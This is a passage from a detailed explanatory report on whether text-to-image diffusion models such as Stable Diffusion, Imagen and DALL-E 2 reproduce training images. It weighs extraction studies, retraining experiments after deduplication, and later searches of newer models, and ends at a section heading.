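Later in 2023, *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli et al.) described the "prevailing belief" that duplicated images were the only cause of copying, and disputed it because captions also matter.

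### Imagen and images without duplicates

After extracting 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Google's Imagen, Nasr and colleagues tried to extract images that were unlike the rest of the training data. They measured the average distance between each image's CLIP embedding and those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours, and selected the images with the largest averages. The idea was that a model has to learn an unusual image mostly from the image itself, because the data contains few others like it.

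Researchers extracted three of the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training data. Each of the three appeared only once in the data, so no deduplication method would have prevented the copying. Three images are too few for a precise rate, and the researchers chose images they thought the model was likely to memorise. The result shows that a large text-to-image model can copy an image that occurs once, but not how often this happens with ordinary images.

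The same method yielded no copies from Stable Diffusion, even when the team tried the 10,000 most unusual images. At the main search's rate of about one in 3,300, 10,000 images would yield about three copies on average, with a roughly 5% chance of finding none. The result makes a high rate among unusual images unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a low one.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that Imagen copies more than Stable Diffusion, but their comparison of duplicated images doesn't really establish this. They extracted 2.3% of the images they tested from Imagen and 0.03% from Stable Diffusion, but for Imagen they tested only the 1,000 most duplicated images, where copying should be most common. If all 107 images extracted from Stable Diffusion were among its 1,000 most duplicated, its comparable rate would be 10.7%. The results for unusual images are better evidence, since they extracted three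 in 500 attempts with Imagen and none in 10,000 with Stable Diffusion.

They suggest that Imagen copies more because it is larger, was trained for longer and had a smaller dataset. According to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Imagen, its main network has 2 billion adjustable weights, and two further networks that enlarge the pictures have 600 million and 400 million. Stable Diffusion has 890 million.

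The team also trained models of different sizes on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they could identify 17.3% of the training images from the smallest model (25 million weights) and 42.6% from the largest (130 million). The increase was not steady, since one model with 58 million weights was about as vulnerable as larger ones. Recognising that an image was in the training data is also much easier than extracting it, so these results support the explanation only indirectly.

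Training length is a less convincing explanation. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) gives 2.5 million training steps for Imagen and 1.2 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4, both with 2,048 images per step. Imagen therefore processed about 5.1 billion images, twice as many as Stable Diffusion. Its training data contained about 860 million image-text pairs, so each was used an average of six times.

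Stable Diffusion was trained on each image in LAION-2B only about once on average. But its later training stages used much smaller subsets. If the last of these had 160 million images, a picture that passed every filter would have appeared more than five times, even without counting the long stage for version 1.2. Such pictures may have been repeated about as often in Stable Diffusion's training as in Imagen's.

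The claim about dataset size has a similar problem. Imagen's dataset was smaller than LAION-2B, but it had more than five times the 160 million images that Nasr and colleagues themselves give for Stable Diffusion. Model size is therefore the most plausible of their three reasons. But the models also differ in other ways, such as their text encoders and Imagen's use of pixels instead of compressed images, and nobody trained versions that differed in only one respect.

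Imagen's developers had reported that they did "not find over-fitting to be an issue", meaning they saw no sign of the model learning its training data at the expense of performing well on new data. This is compatible with copying, because a model can do well on average and still have memorised a few hundred images.

CompVis took no extra steps to deduplicate the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so deduplication can't explain why that version copied less. The technology site Gizmodo had credited the developers' work to deduplicate the data. Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, told the site that a much larger model might copy considerably more.

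### Whether the copying is negligible

Whether copying is rare depends on what we count. Some readers took these results to mean that it hardly matters. Wallace and his colleague Vikash Sehwag themselves called it rare, and Gizmodo reported a rate of 0.03%. United Nations University's *AI Image Generators Replicate Training Data, Pose Privacy Concerns* calls it "statistically insignificant" for now, but warns that rates could rise. Statistical significance is the wrong idea here because it concerns whether a result could be due to chance, and a near-exact copy of a particular photograph is not a coincidence.

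| Question | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a random LAION caption give Stable Diffusion an output that scores above 0.5? | About 170 of 9,000 outputs | 1 in 53 |
| How many of the 350,000 most duplicated images can be extracted from Stable Diffusion in 500 attempts each? | 107 images | 1 in 3,300 |
| How many of the 1,000 most duplicated images can be extracted from Imagen? | 23 images | 1 in 43 |
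| How many of the 500 most unusual images can be extracted from Imagen? | 3 images | 1 in 167 |
| How many of the 10,000 most unusual images can be extracted from Stable Diffusion? | None | Unknown, but probably below 1 in 3,300 |

The first rate is about 60 times the second, even though the second search concentrated on duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues used a looser test, accepted a match with any of 12 million images, and counted every matching output. If a sofa appeared in 20 outputs, they counted it 20 times, whereas Nasr and colleagues would have counted an extracted photograph only once.

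Each of the 94 images that passed the pixel test appeared at least 10 and at most 500 times among the 175 million outputs of the second search, so copies of them made up between one in 186,000 and one in 3,700 of the outputs. This is the closest estimate of a rate per picture from the search, but it applies to people who type the captions of heavily duplicated images, and few users do.

How often the model reproduces a photograph when a user types its caption matters to anyone who appears in it. For every image that the search flagged, at least 2% of outputs were copies. At that rate, a user who generated 35 pictures would have about an even chance of getting one. Nasr and colleagues used only captions and ordinary generation to extract images from Stable Diffusion, and most of the effort went into finding out which images the model had memorised. United Nations University stresses how much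 effort and inside knowledge extraction took, including partial copies of the images and access to the model's code, but the researchers needed those two things only for some of their other experiments.

Copyright lawyers may care more about the share of its training data that a model has memorised. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) summarises a report in which the US Copyright Office notes that this share is disputed, but that even 1% could be significant. For Stable Diffusion, which had 160 million training images, 1% would be 1.6 million. The 107 extracted images are far fewer, about one in every 1.5 million, but 107 is a minimum, since the search left out 99.8% of the training set.

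## Experiments that remove duplicates and retrain

The most direct test of deduplication is to train a model on data with duplicates, retrain it without them, and search both versions for copies. Three teams did this between 2022 and 2024. After deduplication, OpenAI found no copies, researchers at Stability AI found about a fifth as many suspected copies as before, and Nasr and colleagues found about three quarters as many.

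### OpenAI's test for DALL-E 2

OpenAI tested for copying while preparing DALL-E 2, its 2022 text-to-image model. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published that June, earlier internal models sometimes reproduced training images verbatim. The team generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and ranked them by similarity to the training image paired with each caption. They checked the closest matches by eye and found a few hundred true copies, a rate of less than 1%.

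Almost all the copies were simple vector graphics, and every copied image had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain many drawings of the same clock showing different times. If the team found around 300 copies, all of images with near-duplicates, then images without near-duplicates probably accounted for no more than about 1% of the copying.

The team then used a neural network to find groups of similar images and kept one image from each group. To save computing, they clustered the images by similarity and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a subset of the data. Clustering the data five times, with different boundaries each time, raised that to 97%. Five clusterings would have found more than 99.9% if each had missed pairs independently, so some pairs must be much more likely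 than others to end up in different clusters.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. This worried the team because many of the near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways. For example, a model might need images of several near-identical clocks to learn how to show different times. The team trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the second model's images.

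The team repeated the search on a model trained on deduplicated data and found no copies. They also compared all 50,000 outputs with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image other than the one its caption came from, and again found none.

Somepalli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report as evidence that models still copy after deduplication, but it reports the opposite, since the copying it describes happened before deduplication. OpenAI does call deduplication only "a good first step" and says that it doesn't fully explain memorisation. The citation error doesn't affect Somepalli and colleagues' own findings from searching Stable Diffusion 2.1.

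Even with no copies among 50,000 outputs, the rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. But if "a few hundred" meant only 200, copying fell by at least 98%.

The search was much less likely to find images that the model reproduces only occasionally, because the team checked one output per caption. Suppose one in 1,000 unduplicated images were extractable, and the model reproduced each in 1% of the outputs for its caption. Even if all 50,000 captions belonged to unduplicated images, the team would find an average of 0.5 copies, so they would probably find none. OpenAI has not released the model or its training data, so outsiders can't run a longer search.

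### Stability AI's test with small models

Stability AI ran a similar test while developing Stable Diffusion 3. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) trained small models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the baseline, they removed only exact duplicates. For the other model, they also removed near-duplicates, defined as images with an SSCD score above 0.5. They followed OpenAI's clustering approach, but with 16,000 clusters.

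To look for copies, they repeated the search that Nasr and colleagues had run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and flagging each caption that produced at least ten nearly identical outputs. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of flagged captions fivefold. The reduction was also large when they required more or fewer than ten matching outputs.

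The fivefold reduction comes from removing near-duplicates alone, since the baseline already excluded exact duplicates. Removing both kinds could have a considerably larger benefit, because most duplicates in LAION-2B are identical files.

But the test, like the original search, used only prompts from heavily duplicated images, so it did not measure copying of images that occurred only once.

The choice of prompts may also have exaggerated the reduction. If a picture occurs 100 times with 100 different captions, deduplication keeps one copy and its caption. A model that has memorised the remaining image might not reproduce it when researchers use one of the 99 removed captions as a prompt.

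It is also unclear why a fifth of the flagged cases remained, since a threshold of 0.5 is loose enough to remove many images that only partly match. The filter may have missed duplicates that fell into different clusters. OpenAI's single clustering used far fewer clusters and still missed 15% of duplicate pairs, and more clusters create more boundaries that can separate duplicates. Some flagged outputs may also have been plain pictures that resembled each other without copying anything, or the model may have memorised images that were left in the data once. The fivefold figure is based on a count of suspected copies, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

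### The CIFAR-10 test

Nasr and colleagues found a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10. They used the free tool imagededup to remove 5,275 of its 50,000 images, each with a similarity above 0.85 to another image. They then retrained on the rest and generated about a million images. The number of distinct training images they could extract fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The original search had counted duplicates only once, so the number didn't fall merely because there were fewer versions of each picture to find.

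These two numbers are probably not comparable. The 1,280 images came from 16 models, each of which was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 and generated 65,536 images. Nasr and colleagues describe the 986 images as coming from a single model that generated all one million images.

A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 would be a fairer comparison. The team tested two such models from other developers, again generating about a million outputs from each, and extracted 232 and 301 images. Measured against those counts, the 986 images extracted after deduplication would mean that deduplication more than tripled copying, which is hard to believe. The team may have retrained all 16 models and loosely described them as one, in which case the 23% reduction is a fair estimate. Otherwise, the difference between the counts before and after deduplication also reflects differences in training.

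Some of the extracted images may not be real copies. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) applied the same relative distance to 5,000 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model. Most of the ten closest matches were blurry pictures of nearly one colour, which they judged not to be copies. If many of the 1,280 and 986 images are false matches of this kind, deduplication wouldn't remove them, so the reduction in real copying could be larger than 23%. But 5,000 outputs are too few to estimate the share of false matches, because at the rate of 301 per million they would contain only one or two copied images.

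More recent work suggests that duplicates account for most of the copying on CIFAR-10. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) searched up to 300,000 outputs of a public CIFAR-10 model from OpenAI, apparently the one from which Nasr and colleagues extracted 301 images. They found no more close matches to training images than to images outside the training set, and the images they did recover belonged to clusters of near-duplicates. If duplicates do account for most of the copying, deduplication should have removed far more than 23% of it. The half-size training sets may explain part of the discrepancy, and false matches may explain some of the rest.

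*The Vendiscope* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Across 13 image generators, the CIFAR-10 images that most closely matched generated images were those that added least to the dataset's diversity, as duplicates do. This evidence is weaker because a typical photograph of a car will resemble some generated car even if the model has copied nothing.

### Adding duplicates on purpose

López Amado and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, adding duplicates to a dataset before training. They chose 64 CIFAR-10 images and repeated each between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 outputs from the resulting model, 16,605 were copies of these images. These copies made up a third of the outputs, although the repeated images made up only about a fifth of the training data. Outputs from the public model, which was trained on the same images without the added repeats, showed no such copying.

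*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports the same pattern for models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which a subset of the images was duplicated. The models memorised the duplicated images and otherwise produced new images.

A model can store information about an image after far fewer repeats than it takes to produce a copy. Nasr and colleagues tested this with "canaries", artificial images that researchers insert into training data to see whether a model remembers them. Theirs consisted of random noise. They measured each canary's exposure, which compares the model's loss on it with the loss on similar images that they left out of training. The usual formula is

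$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

where $N$ is the number of images compared and $r$ is the canary's rank when they are ordered from lowest loss to highest. The maximum in this test was 10, which corresponds to ranking first among about 1,000 images. Some canaries reached it after only two insertions. Exposure didn't rise steadily with further insertions, possibly because some canaries are harder to memorise than others.

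Exposure shows that the model denoises an image unusually well, but not that it would ever generate the image, so two copies may not be enough for replication. The canaries are also random noise, unlike any photograph, so results for them may not apply to ordinary pictures.

López Amado and colleagues measured memory and copying in one experiment. They trained models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a few images from other sources, each added 1 to 32 times, and generated 100,000 outputs per model. Added images with up to four copies almost never appeared in the outputs. Those with eight copies appeared about 1 to 14 times on average, depending on the source, and every image with 16 or more copies appeared.

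To test whether the model had memorised an image, the team repeatedly passed the image through the denoising network at a fixed noise level. A memorised image stays almost unchanged even at high noise levels, while other images drift away from the original. The test flagged 8 of the 12 coloured handwritten digits that the team had added to the training data once, and all 12 that they had added twice. These digits were unlike the rest of the data, and the test was much less sensitive to added images that resembled the rest.

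Deduplication may therefore stop a model from producing an image at random while leaving it memorized. In a text-to-image model, the right caption might produce an image that would almost never appear by chance. This experiment couldn't test that because its CIFAR-10 models didn't use text prompts.

Kriplani and colleagues deliberately duplicated some of a text-to-image model's training images, but their result is hard to use. They trained a new network with Stable Diffusion 2.1's architecture on 200,000 LAION images, repeating some of them between 10 and 2,000 times. Every image had a grey border of a random shade, and they tested whether the model could fill in the right shade when given the rest of the picture.

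For 1,000 images with ten repeats each, the model came within 0.1 of the right shade, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 176 cases, while random guessing would get about 190 right. The model also did little or no better than chance on images with more repeats, though the two highest levels had only ten images each, too few to show much. The team lists heavy duplication as a weakness of the method. The experiment therefore can't show how many repeats lead to copying.

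### Why the reductions differ

The three tests that removed duplicates differed in several ways that could affect the result:

| Test | Duplicates removed | Search for copies | Change in copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost a quarter of the data, including variants of one drawing | One output for each of 50,000 training captions | From a few hundred to none |
| Esser and colleagues | Near-duplicates with SSCD scores above 0.5, after exact duplicates | 500 outputs for each of 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated images | Down 80%, counting suspected copies |
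| Nasr and colleagues | About 11% of CIFAR-10 | About a million outputs without prompts | Down 23%, if the counts are comparable |

Dataset size probably has a large effect on how much copying remains after duplicates are removed. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that the training time before memorisation begins grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images. This also held when the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION. With a small dataset like CIFAR-10, a model trains on every image many times, so it may memorise some of them even without duplicates. In a web-scale dataset, perhaps only heavily repeated images appear often enough to be memorised, in which case deduplication should remove most of the copying.

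Nasr and colleagues also expect deduplication to work much better on large datasets, because they saw a stronger link between duplication and extraction in models like Stable Diffusion. However, their main search of Stable Diffusion covered only heavily duplicated images. López Amado and colleagues found no copies of unrepeated CIFAR-10 images, which also suggests that dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

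Deduplication makes a dataset smaller, which can counteract the reduction in copying. If developers remove a quarter of the images but train for the same number of steps, the model sees each remaining image a third more often. This increase should matter little for images the model sees only a few times, but could matter on a small dataset.

The strength of the filter varies just as widely in current practice. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, reports that removing exact duplicates takes out about 3–5% of a typical set of web images, and perceptual hashing about 8% more. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports removing about 20% with SSCD, both to reduce the risk of memorisation and to make training more efficient. Some of the difference may come from the datasets, but "deduplicated" training data may have gone through anything from a check for identical files to a filter that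 treats two clocks showing different times as the same picture. OpenAI's result is for a filter of the second kind, so we shouldn't expect the same from a check for identical files.

What we can learn from these tests may depend most on which images the researchers searched for. Esser and colleagues concentrated on heavily duplicated images, where deduplication removes the most images. OpenAI's captions probably included many from images that occurred only once, but generating one output per caption could easily miss a copy. Nasr and colleagues had no prompts for their CIFAR-10 models, so they could find only images that the models produced by chance. None of the three tests made hundreds of attempts to extract unduplicated images from a large text-to-image model before and after deduplication.

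## Copies found in Stable Diffusion 2 and other deduplicated models

The retraining tests relied on small or unreleased models. Researchers have also searched released models whose developers had removed duplicates, mainly Stable Diffusion 2. They still found copies, though far fewer exact copies than in Stable Diffusion 1 and about half as many template copies.

A confirmed copy proves that a model can reproduce that image. The number of copies found is a minimum, because no search covers every prompt and every training image. If fewer copies are found in version 2 than in version 1, deduplication may not be the reason, since Stability AI changed other things at the same time.

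### Prompts from real users

In the broadest search of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Somepalli and colleagues found that about 1,200 of 100,000 outputs (1.2%) had an SSCD score above 0.5. To find out what ordinary users would get, they drew prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion.

Some of the prompts behind these matches named what the copied picture showed, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. Others gave the user no reason to expect a copy. One person asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, and the output matched a picture of orchids whose caption mentions neither fire nor a black background.

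With 100,000 outputs, chance alone would change the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The main uncertainty is how many copies the search missed and how many of its matches were false.

The rate may be too low because the team searched only about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the training data. If each copied image occurred once, a full search would find about two and a half times as many copies, or 3%. The partial search would miss fewer copies of images that still had near-duplicates in the data. If five versions of a picture were scattered at random, searching 40% of the data would have a 92% chance of including at least one. The rate may also be too low because SSCD misses some copies, especially small fragments.

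The rate may be too high because some matches were not copies. Somepalli and colleagues show examples in which the output had a simple texture or resembled the training image only in style. A few involved cartoon-like pictures, which SSCD may handle less well because its developers trained it mostly on photographs. The team doesn't report how many of the 1,200 matches were false. Comparing each output with 400 million images also makes it more likely that an unrelated picture will score above 0.5.

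It would help settle this to search for the same outputs in a collection of images that the model was never trained on, where every match would be false. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, criticise the field for counting scores above a threshold without such a comparison. One of their tests, which ranked each image's similarity to its outputs against that of random images, wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised. A generated image of a rug will resemble a particular photograph of a rug more than it resembles a random picture, even if the model has copied nothing.

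The results fit a true copying rate between a few tenths of a percent and about 3%. The rate is unlikely to be much lower, because it would fall below 0.1% only if more than nine in ten matches were false. Even at 0.1%, one picture in every thousand would be a copy, so a popular model would soon produce many.

A smaller search found a similar rate using a weaker test. In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 2 on 5,000 captions from a 12-million-image subset of the training data. For 67 captions, or 1.3%, the output had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to an image in that subset. They then generated 75 more images for each of these captions, and 41% of the new outputs passed the same threshold. For 21 of the 67 captions, the average similarity was above the threshold, so the close match did not depend on one random starting point. But CLIP measures shared content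 as well as copying, and generating more images doesn't separate the two. For example, a caption that names a famous Van Gogh painting will keep producing pictures that CLIP rates as similar to the original.

### Pictures with hundreds of duplicates

Somepalli and colleagues also tested whether version 2.1 still copied the most repeated pictures. They had found roughly 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images in a slice of LAION-2B. They gave versions 1.4 and 2.1 40 captions from each group, about 2,000 in total, and used SSCD to check whether each output matched the group its caption came from.

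Version 1.4 copied images from some of the groups, with scores above 0.4, but only those whose captions were also similar to each other. According to the paper's main text, version 2.1 copied almost none, but the chart's caption mentions "a number of replicated generations" from groups with similar captions.

This is a fairer comparison of the two versions than the overall rates of 1.88% and 1.2%, because both models received the same prompts and the researchers looked for the same pictures. It suggests version 2.1 had largely stopped copying pictures with hundreds of near-identical repeats.

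The 1.2% rate from user prompts is consistent with this. Large groups of near-identical images are the easiest for a duplicate filter to catch, and even a check for identical files could have removed most of a group. The search with user prompts could find copies of any of 400 million images, including pictures with few repeats and pictures that share a layout but differ in one region. If 1.2% of the outputs in the group test had also been copies of some image, there would have been about 24, but the team would have counted only those that matched the group their caption came from.

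The most likely explanation is that Stability AI's filter removed the repeats it was designed to find, and version 2.1 copied other images that the filter left in the data. But the group test covered only about 50 pictures from 8 million entries, so it can't show how completely the filter worked across the whole dataset.

### Exact copies and template copies

Webster counted exact copies and template copies separately. A typical template copy is a product photo of a room in which only the rug has changed.

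His search relied on the observation that a memorised caption often produces a recognisable picture after a single denoising step, while other captions produce only a blur. He took the captions of the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B and measured how strongly Stable Diffusion 1 changed pure noise in one step:

$$\text{DCS}(c) = \lVert \sigma_1\epsilon - D(\sigma_1\epsilon, c)\rVert^2$$

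Here $\sigma_1\epsilon$ is the starting noise, $c$ is the caption, and $D$ is the picture the model predicts from them. A high score suggests that the final picture is already determined at the start. Webster kept the 30,000 captions with the highest scores.

For version 2, he then generated four one-step images per caption and checked whether their edges fell in the same places, which tends to happen when the model has memorised the image. This took four runs of the network per caption. He estimated that the earlier search of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated 500 full images per caption, needed at least 2,000 times as many runs.

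Webster generated full images for the highest-ranked captions. To find exact copies, he compared each output with the training image its caption belonged to. For the rest, he searched LAION-2B for the closest image. He counted the output as a retrieved copy if the whole image matched, and as a template copy if it matched only after he masked the region that varies.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Exact copies | Template copies | Retrieved copies |
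|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | At least partly | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

DeepFloyd IF is an open model from 2023 that generates images in several stages, and Midjourney is a commercial service. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further.

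From version 1 to version 2, exact copies fell by 94% and template copies by 53%, so template copies' share of all copies rose from 29% to 84%. We would expect this if a filter removed identical and nearly identical images but left pictures with a shared layout.

Webster writes that he found no exact copies in version 2, but his table lists four, and he doesn't explain the difference. This hardly affects the comparison with version 1, but the table suggests that exact copying did not end.

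Template copies from version 2 can be about as close to the originals as those from version 1. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, selected Webster's prompts with strong template copying and generated four images for each. The average SSCD score was 0.776 for version 1.4 and 0.735 for version 2.0. Across all 500 of Webster's examples, including those with little or no copying, the averages were 0.524 and 0.333, so version 2.0 copied less overall.

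The table probably understates copying in every model except those based on version 1. Webster used Stable Diffusion 1 to choose the 30,000 captions, so an image that only version 2 had memorised could easily have dropped out before he tested version 2. He tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney on the top prompts from version 1 instead of running a separate search for each, and for Midjourney he entered only about 100 prompts, by hand. Their counts therefore mostly show how many of version 1's copies they share.

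The checks also missed some copies. A slightly different crop or a small distortion could make a copied picture fail the pixel test. One Midjourney output fell just short of the limit even though the model produced almost the same picture each time. Webster also saw copied fragments that had moved to another part of the image, which his masks could not handle.

Some prompts on Webster's list do not reliably produce copies of the intended images. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, examined the 500 candidate prompts for version 1. Some produced a copy only from particular starting points, and others gave badly degraded images or matched a different training image from the intended one. Webster had labelled only 345 of the 500 as copies, but later researchers often used the whole list as if every prompt were memorised. The list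 is also getting harder to recheck because, according to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), some links to the original images no longer work.

### A search without the training data

Hong and colleagues built MemBench, a collection of prompts that trigger memorised images. LAION had withdrawn its dataset by then, so they searched for the prompts without relying on LAION captions.

They measured how much a prompt $p$ changes the model's noise prediction at the first step, compared with an empty prompt:

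$$D_\theta(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_T, p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T, \varnothing)\rVert\right]$$

The average is over different samples of the starting noise $x_T$. A memorised prompt tends to have a high value because it pulls the model strongly towards one picture from the beginning.

The program started with a row of blanks and changed one randomly chosen word at a time. A language model suggested words that would fit, and the program picked among them at random, favouring words that raised $D_\theta$. Over many rounds, this turned the blanks into a prompt likely to trigger copying.

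The researchers then generated 100 images per candidate prompt and used SSCD to look for groups of at least 20 similar images. They entered images from these groups into a reverse image search engine and checked the results by eye. They got more prompts by varying those they had found and those on Webster's list.

| Model | Distinct images on Webster's list | Distinct images in MemBench | Trigger prompts in MemBench |
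|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 111 | 151 | 3,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 25 | 55 | 1,500 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 | 51 | 309 |
| Realistic Vision | 119 | 148 | 1,352 |

Images with the same layout count as one here, so one entry may represent a series of products. The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much a model copies, because the team deliberately wrote many variations for each image.

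MemBench has 36% more images than Webster's list for Stable Diffusion 1, but more than twice as many for version 2 and three times as many for DeepFloyd IF. This fits the suspicion that a search based on version 1 had missed many copies in the other models. But the increases also depend on how long the team searched each model, so they don't measure exactly how much Webster missed.

We can't conclude that version 2 has memorised about a third as many images as version 1. Finding one memorised image took about two hours on a powerful GPU, and Hong and colleagues write that they ran out of time after finding 55. The requirement for 20 similar outputs out of 100 also excluded images that the model reproduces only occasionally.

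The team had to search the web as a stand-in for the training data. A match shows that a picture exists online, but not that Stability AI used that particular file. If an output matches a product photo in every detail, the model very probably learned it from that photo or a near-copy. But the search can't show how many times the image occurred in the training data, or whether any duplicates survived the filter.

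Majhi and Bagchi later checked some of the MemBench images for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a stricter statistical test. They took control images that the model had not memorised, generated outputs for them in the same way, and asked how often a control scored at least as high as the suspected copy:

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_{c_j} \ge s_i\}}{N+1}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the suspected image, $s_{c_j}$ is the score of control $j$, and $N$ is the number of controls. They then selected images so that, on average, at most 5% of those selected would be false positives. The test confirmed 36 of 61 images, or 46 with a score that responds to occasional copies.

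An image that failed the test may still be memorised, since the model might copy it too rarely or too loosely to stand out from the controls. But the result shows how much a count can depend on the test, even for images that people had checked by eye. The count of 55 for version 2 needs the same kind of audit before we can compare it closely with the count for version 1.

### Deduplication or the new text encoder

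Exact copies became much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2, and most researchers credit deduplication. Kim and No instead think the main reason is an accidental change in how the model handles short prompts.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder always produces 77 vectors, one for each piece of text, or token. If a prompt is shorter, version 1 fills the remaining places by repeating the marker that ends the text. Version 1's encoder, CLIP, was trained so that the vector for this marker summarises the whole caption, so a short prompt gives the image model dozens of near-identical summaries. Every memorised prompt reported in earlier studies was under 40 tokens long, which leaves more than 30 places to fill. Version 2 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP, and fills the places with a neutral symbol.

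Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably make version 1.4 produce a copy. They changed the text vectors and measured how similar the new output was to the original one:

| Change to the text vectors | Average SSCD score |
|---|---|
| Blank out the end marker but keep the repeats | 0.95 |
| Blank out the words but keep the marker and the repeats | 0.42 |
| Fill the empty places with exclamation marks | 0.14 |
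| Fill with exclamation marks and blank out the end marker | 0.08 |

In version 1.4, the repeats therefore play a large part in triggering a copy. They contain so much of the caption's information that the output stays fairly similar even without the vectors for the words.

But Kim and No changed the filling only after training. Version 1.4 had learned its images together with the repeated markers, so removing the markers takes away a cue the model relied on. A model that had never seen the repeats might have learned to use a different cue. Testing this would require training two models on the same data with different filling, which Kim and No did not do.

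Duplicates also appear to matter when the model's design stays the same. In Stability AI's retraining test, two small models shared the design of version 2.1, and removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies by 80%. If those models also used the new text encoder, its neutral filling can't have been enough to prevent most copying on its own.

The two explanations could both be true. Deduplication gives a model fewer chances to learn a particular picture, and the new padding may make it harder for a short prompt to reproduce that picture. No published comparison of versions 1 and 2 separates the two effects. Comparing either version with DeepFloyd IF doesn't separate them either, because DeepFloyd IF has a different overall design.

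### Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and later versions of Midjourney

Much less is known about newer models. Kim and No wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or Black Forest Labs' FLUX models for memorisation. Hong and colleagues had tried their prompt search on Stable Diffusion 3, but most tests of newer models have reused prompts that made older models copy training images.

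Zhao and colleagues tried Webster's 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.0. Only 39 produced SSCD scores above 0.3, a threshold far below the usual 0.5, and those 39 averaged 0.337. If the researchers applied that threshold to each prompt's average score, at most seven prompts could have averaged above 0.5. Stable Diffusion 3.0 therefore no longer produces most of the copies that these prompts used to trigger.

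That is encouraging, but the model may still have memorised other images. Stable Diffusion 3.0 has a different kind of network and different training data, so it may take different prompts to find them. Prompts from version 1 missed memorised images in DeepFloyd IF, where Hong and colleagues found three times as many as Webster had found with those prompts.

Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found template copies in several newer models. They collected 108 ordinary product terms from shopping websites, such as "area rug" and "beach towel", and added short descriptions like "floral" or "galaxy". Forty-three of these terms led to at least one copied layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the team identified 67 layouts in total. DeepFloyd IF also reproduced some layouts that the team had not seen in version 1.4.

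The researchers then tried terms that had produced copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1. All three still produced some template copies, though fewer than the older models. For example, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still led Midjourney v6.1 to produce pictures that closely resembled the source photograph. Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes reproduced only parts of a layout. Given the full product title of a beach towel, it produced images that no longer matched the original photo as a whole but still included a person in the same pose.

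Yarkoni and colleagues give examples of copying by the newer models but no copying rate, and they identified many of the copies by eye. They asked 70 volunteers to judge pairs of images, and the volunteers largely agreed with them, but nearly all of the paper's experiments used version 1.4. The findings for newer models are good evidence that template copying still happens, but they give little indication of how common it is.

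We can also learn little about deduplication from FLUX and Midjourney. Midjourney has not disclosed its training data, and without knowing how a developer filtered its data, we can't tell whether a copied layout got through a careful filter or was never filtered.

Whole-image copies seem to be rare in recent work. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicate copies as difficult to obtain from modern models, and its test set of 1,200 image pairs contains only about 25. But the researchers assembled the set by hand and took some examples from earlier studies, so this proportion doesn't measure how often models copy. One of the models they tested, Stable Diffusion 2.1, is also an older model.

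To estimate how much the newest models copy, researchers would need to either start with those models' own weak points, as Hong and colleagues did for version 2, or repeat the search with 100,000 user prompts. The second option requires the training images, which many developers no longer publish.

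## Shared layouts and watermarks that duplicate filters miss

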